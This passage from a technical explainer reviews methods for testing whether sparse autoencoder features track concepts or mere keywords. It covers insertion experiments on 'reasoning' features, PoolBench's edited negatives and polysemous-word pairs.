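A regression with an L1 penalty then predicts the adjusted labels from the adjusted features, with extra weight on documents from rare groups. For an ordinary linear regression, subtracting the averages is equivalent to giving each group its own constant. In a synthetic test where the relevant groups were rare, the selected features' descriptions matched the known answers with an average F1 of 0.53, compared with 0.23 for selection without the adjustment.

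The adjustment fails if a feature is positively associated with the label in one group and negatively in another, because the two effects cancel. Xu and colleagues therefore add the product of each feature and the background variable as a further input, which raised F1 from 0.36 to 0.58 in a test built around such reversals. The nested models above have the same problem, and adding a term b₃sf fixes it.

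On real speeches and classroom transcripts, experts gave an average helpfulness rating of 3.1 out of 5 to hypotheses that only the adjusted method found, and 2.5 to those that only the unadjusted method found. Each average covers only five hypotheses. The background variables were whether a speech discussed policy or procedure and how well a teacher managed behaviour, so this isn't a test against a word classifier either. It would be one if documents were grouped by their held-out scores from a word classifier. The regression would then favour features that separate positive from negative documents with similar scores.

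## Experiments that change the text

When a concept and its vocabulary nearly always occur together, a regression on existing documents can't separate them. Researchers can separate them by editing the documents to control both which words appear and what the text is about. Adding keywords to a text that lacks the concept tests whether the words are sufficient to activate the feature. Removing the keywords from a text that has the concept, or paraphrasing to avoid them, tests whether they are necessary.

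Neither test can replace the other. If a feature is active on every use of "fire" and also on descriptions of burning buildings that avoid the word, the word is sufficient but not necessary. If the feature is active only on uses of "fire" that refer to something burning, the word is necessary but not sufficient.

### Four kinds of short text

The smallest useful set has four texts, one for each combination of concept and keyword.

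| | With "fire" | Without "fire" |
|---|---|---|
| About a building fire | A fire destroyed the warehouse before the crews arrived. | The warehouse burned to the ground before the crews arrived. |
| About something else | The manager had to fire the cook before the guests arrived. | The manager had to thank the cook before the guests arrived. |

The next table gives the expected activations of five invented features. The word effect is the average increase in activation from adding the word, and the concept effect is the average increase from making the text about a fire. The interaction is how much more the word increases activation in texts about fires than in other texts.

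| Feature | Fire, word | Fire, no word | No fire, word | No fire, no word | Word effect | Concept effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword detector | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Concept detector | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Mixture of the two | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| The word, only in the right sense | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Either the word or the concept | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | −10 |

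All five features match one another on fire texts that contain the word and on non-fire texts that don't, and most documents in an ordinary collection are one of these two kinds. The last three features also have the same average effects, so only the interaction distinguishes them.

One set of four texts would be weak evidence about a real feature, since a single unusual word could change the result. A researcher might write fifty sets, keep the subject and length similar within each, and average the effects. The fire texts without the keyword can still contain other fire words, such as "burned", so a feature that responds to ten fire words could look like a concept detector. To catch this, the researcher can run a trained word classifier on these texts and rewrite any that it still labels as being about fire. The insertions also need a control, such as an unrelated word of similar frequency,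 because a feature may respond to anything odd in an otherwise normal sentence.

Some existing tests cover part of this table. AxBench's hard negatives contain the keyword without the concept, and testing an English-trained classifier on Russian texts removes nearly all the English words.

### Adding words to ordinary text

Several research groups have found SAE features that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, and have interpreted them as reasoning features. But written reasoning often contains expressions such as "wait" and "first, I need to", so a feature that responds to those expressions would show the same difference.

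Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested such features in six open models. Their reasoning texts came from two collections, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions, both with written-out reasoning. The non-reasoning texts came from the Pile, a large collection of general text. They cut the texts to 64 tokens, took each feature's maximum activation, and ranked the features by Cohen's d:

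d = (M₁ − M₀) / s

M₁ and M₀ are the mean activations on reasoning and non-reasoning text, and s is the pooled standard deviation within the two groups. For each configuration (a combination of model, layer, dataset and ranking method), the top 100 features became the candidates. In the 14 main configurations, the candidates' average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04. If the two groups are the same size, this corresponds to a correlation with the label of about 0.32 to 0.46.

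For each candidate feature, the researchers found the tokens and short sequences on which it was most active. They inserted three top tokens, two top bigrams (two-token sequences) or one top trigram into 500 non-reasoning texts. The three tokens could go at the start, be spread through the text or replace existing words, and some variants also included the words that usually come before them. The researchers then classified each feature by Cohen's d, this time comparing edited with unedited texts, and used only the result from the most effective of the eight methods.

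The table gives the totals of the published counts for the 14 main configurations. Its third column converts d to an AUROC, shown as a percentage, assuming normally distributed activations.

| Class | Cohen's d | Edited text scores higher | Share of 1,400 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | at least 71% | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 64–71% | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 56–64% | 18% |
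| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | under 56% | 26% |

Across the 14 main configurations, the share of candidates that fell into one of the first three classes ranged from 45% to 90%. The paper's abstract gives this range for all 22 configurations, but including the other eight, which cover three more models and two other ranking methods, widens it to 43% to 96%.

### How much the insertions explain

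The headline range includes small effects. A feature counts as weakly token-driven even if an edited text outscores an unedited one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for no effect. It would be misleading to say that the words "activated" such a feature. Large effects, which indicate strong dependence on a few words, account for 23% to 66% of the candidates in the main configurations but only 1% to 8% for the two Gemma 2 models.

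Chance can't explain much of the result, even though it uses the best of eight methods. With 500 texts in each group, the standard error of d is about 0.06, so a feature that the words didn't affect would reach 0.2 in at least one of eight attempts less than 1% of the time. But the classes describe the most effective edit, and a typical edit would have a smaller effect.

In the configuration Ma and colleagues use to compare the methods, inserting tokens at the start of the text worked best for 70% of the features. A response on those tokens can't depend on earlier text, because there is none. However, some of the effect may come from starting a text with any three disconnected words. Inserting three random tokens as a control would measure that part.

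The strongest evidence for the role of words comes from comparing the two uses of Cohen's d. In eight of the 14 main configurations, the best insertion, which edited about 5% of the tokens, had a larger average effect than the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning text used to select the candidate features.

The absolute activations give a less clear result. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, on the mathematics dataset, the mean activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text. Ma and colleagues describe this as parity, but the medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure the insertion closed only about a third of the gap between ordinary and reasoning text. A few very active features probably dominate the means.

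A feature can also respond strongly to a word without depending on it for most of its activity. At layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, on the mathematics dataset, 90 of the 100 candidate features changed activation when the researchers inserted words. But the median candidate had only 27% of its total activation on its 30 top tokens. Less typical vocabulary, context or both may account for the rest.

Insertion compares only the two kinds of text that lack the concept. In the fire example, the mixed feature would rise from 0 to 5 and count as token-driven, even though half of its response comes from the concept. The feature for "fire" in the right sense would stay at 0 and count as context-dependent, even though it is never active without the word. To distinguish these cases, the researcher must also edit texts that have the concept.

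### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Ma and colleagues did this for at most 20 of the context-dependent features from each configuration. They gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro a feature's top tokens and some reasoning texts that activated it, and the model proposed an explanation of what the feature detects. The model then wrote non-reasoning texts that should activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning texts that should not. A non-reasoning text succeeded if the feature's activation on it exceeded half of the feature's maximum on reasoning text, and a paraphrase succeeded if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Each round produced five candidates of each kind, and the procedure stopped after three successes of each kind or ten rounds.

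Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236 of them. None of the 126 features from the other models and ranking methods were classified as genuine either.

One feature was highly active on a passage about sharing 17 sweets between two children, with phrases such as "I should consider". It was also active on instructions for assembling a bookshelf that began "I first need to determine which board is the bottom piece". When Gemini paraphrased the division problem without the first-person planning, the feature did not activate. This is good evidence that the feature follows a style of writing. The bookshelf text is a debatable example of text without reasoning, though, since working out which board goes at the bottom is arguably simple reasoning.

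The standard is strict because a genuine feature must activate reliably on reasoning, even when it is paraphrased, and must not activate on the associated phrases alone. A feature that responded wrongly to 10% of the texts in each group would still produce three errors of each kind within ten rounds about four times in five. In practice the features failed much faster. Ma and colleagues report that 75% of them needed no more than two rounds, although this figure covers 153 features instead of 248. Three errors in at most ten attempts is a high error rate, so strictness alone probably doesn't explain the result. It would still help to see a feature pass, because a procedure that rejects every feature might also reject a genuine one.

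A feature that fails as a reasoning feature isn't necessarily a keyword detector. Gemini described one feature as active on "to" when it expresses purpose or necessity, as in "I need to". A count of "to" can't distinguish this from "to the shop", so if the description is right, the feature uses context even though it isn't specific to reasoning. Many of the other descriptions are also of sentence patterns, some of which two-word terms might capture.

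The top features also depended heavily on the dataset. For the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 features on mathematics and the top 100 on general questions had only 11 to 32 in common, depending on model and layer. We would expect more overlap if the SAEs had several features for reasoning in general.

### Why a sparsity penalty might favour words

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might pick up cues instead of reasoning. They treat the activation vector on a reasoning text as the sum of two parts. One is a stable cue, such as the trace of the word "wait", which always points in the same direction. The other is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread evenly over many directions. The SAE has a latent for every direction and pays an L1 penalty of strength λ on their activations. If the vector has a component of size x in some direction, and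 the directions are at right angles, the best activation for that latent is

z = sign(x) × max(|x| − λ/2, 0)

An L1 penalty shrinks a classifier's weights by this rule, here with a cut-off of λ/2. Suppose the cue and the varied part each have a total size of 1, and λ is 0.4, so the cut-off is 0.2. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. If the varied part is spread over 100 directions, each component has a typical size of 0.1, half the cut-off, and only about 1% of the part's squared length remains. If it is spread over four directions, about half remains.

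The argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If the model marked every reasoning step the same way, that mark would survive the penalty just as "wait" does. Ma and colleagues call the analysis simplified and say it is meant to motivate the experiments. The analysis describes an ideal set of latents and leaves out how an SAE learns them.

Ma and colleagues' experiments test only whether a single feature, selected by its difference in activation, represents reasoning and nothing else. A feature might respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or the relevant information might be spread over many features. Ma and colleagues also don't treat words and reasoning as opposites, since wording can be part of how reasoning is expressed. They recommend treating a difference in activation as a hypothesis to test by editing the text.

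### Removing the marker words

*PoolBench*, the benchmark of pooling methods, removes words on a larger scale. For seven of its 17 concepts, including causation and hedging, each negative passage is a positive one with the marker words removed or replaced. The two versions have the same topic and source, and their lengths differ by at most 25 tokens. For the other ten concepts, the negatives are different passages, often from a different kind of source. For bureaucratic writing, for instance, the positives come from legislative bills and the negatives from Yelp reviews.

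A logistic probe on the pooled activations of three language models had these average AUROCs:

| Concept | Negative passages | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | Same passage, edited | 0.389 |
| Hedging | Same passage, edited | 0.405 |
| Contrast | Same passage, edited | 0.408 |
| Legal formality | Same passage, edited | 0.412 |
| Frustration, conditionality | Same passage, edited | between 0.70 and 0.90 |
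| Bureaucratic writing | Different passages | 0.945 |
| Code documentation | Different passages | 0.948 |

The high scores at the bottom of the table may come in large part from differences in topic and source, which the edited passages hold constant. The concepts also differ, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gap comes from the negative examples. Negation, another concept with edited passages, is also among the five hardest.

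Among the lowest scores in *PoolBench* is an AUROC of 0.39, which is far below chance, since the standard error near 0.5 is roughly 0.015 with about 700 passages in each class. *PoolBench* describes these scores as near chance and attributes them to a limit in what the models represent, but the cross-validation could be responsible. If the two versions of a passage end up in different folds, the probe may learn from the positive version that the topic is positive and then score the near-identical negative version as positive too. We would expect this to push the AUROC below 0.5. Keeping both versions in one fold would prevent it, and the researcher could then count how often the probe scores the positive version above its negative twin.

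A keyword rule that looks for the concept's defining markers should separate the two versions almost perfectly, because the benchmark rejects negative passages that contain any of them. The language models receive the same words, which also makes a limit in their representations an unlikely explanation. It seems more likely that a few markers have little influence on a vector that summarises 300 to 500 tokens, or that the probe fails to find them.

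These passages can't separate a concept from its keywords either, because the label changes whenever the keywords do. "The beam burned because the wire sparked" would be labeled as causation, and "The wire sparked. The beam burned" would not, although most readers would infer the same cause. Testing whether the keywords are necessary requires passages like the second one that are labeled as causation.

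### Keeping the word and changing its sense

Researchers can also keep a word and change its meaning. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2025) uses 1,112 pairs of short contexts that share a target word. The word has the same sense in half of the pairs and different senses in the other half, as with "space" in "outer space" and "space" between someone's teeth. A feature that detected only the word, like the single-token features in GPT-2 Small, would be equally active in both contexts.

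For each context, the researchers recorded which SAE feature was most active on the target word. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the top feature is the same when the word's sense is the same and different when the sense is different. An SAE whose top feature depended only on the word would score 0.50. The results below are for publicly available SAEs.

| Model | Top feature changes, same sense | Top feature changes, different sense | Accuracy |
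|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 6% | 38% | 0.66 |
| Pythia 70M | 28% | 32% | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26% | 30% | 0.52 |

In GPT-2 Small, the top feature is clearly more likely to change when the word's sense changes, but 62% of the different-sense pairs still have the same top feature. In the other two models, the top feature changes almost as often when the sense stays the same as when it changes. The difference in each is four percentage points, which is within sampling error, so this test gives no real evidence that the top features in these two models follow word senses.

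The senses may still be present in other features. If the most active feature on "space" represents the word itself and the second most active represents astronomy, the test misses the astronomy feature. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top feature may reflect something unrelated to the word's meaning. In some cases, the top feature does follow the sense. They converted the top features for "space" into the output words they promote, which included "shuttle" and "gravity" in the astronaut context and included "occupied" and "vacated" in the teeth context.

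Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 Small. At layer 4, accuracy rose from 0.60 with 6,144 latents to 0.67 with 49,152, but doubling the larger number didn't improve it further. The top feature changed with the sense more often from about layer 6 onwards. It also changed more often in SAEs trained on the output of attention, the part of the model that moves information between tokens. Minegishi and colleagues conclude from this that attention helps to distinguish senses.

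That is plausible, since the sense of a word depends on the words around it, but the measure has a weakness, which they point out. An SAE whose top feature was random would get a nearly perfect score, because the top feature would change in almost every different-sense pair. The attention SAE also did worse on F1, which depends on keeping the same top feature for the same sense, so some of its changes probably had nothing to do with meaning. A better test of whether the SAE represents the sense would compare all the active features on the word and check whether they are more alike in same-sense pairs than in different-sense pairs.
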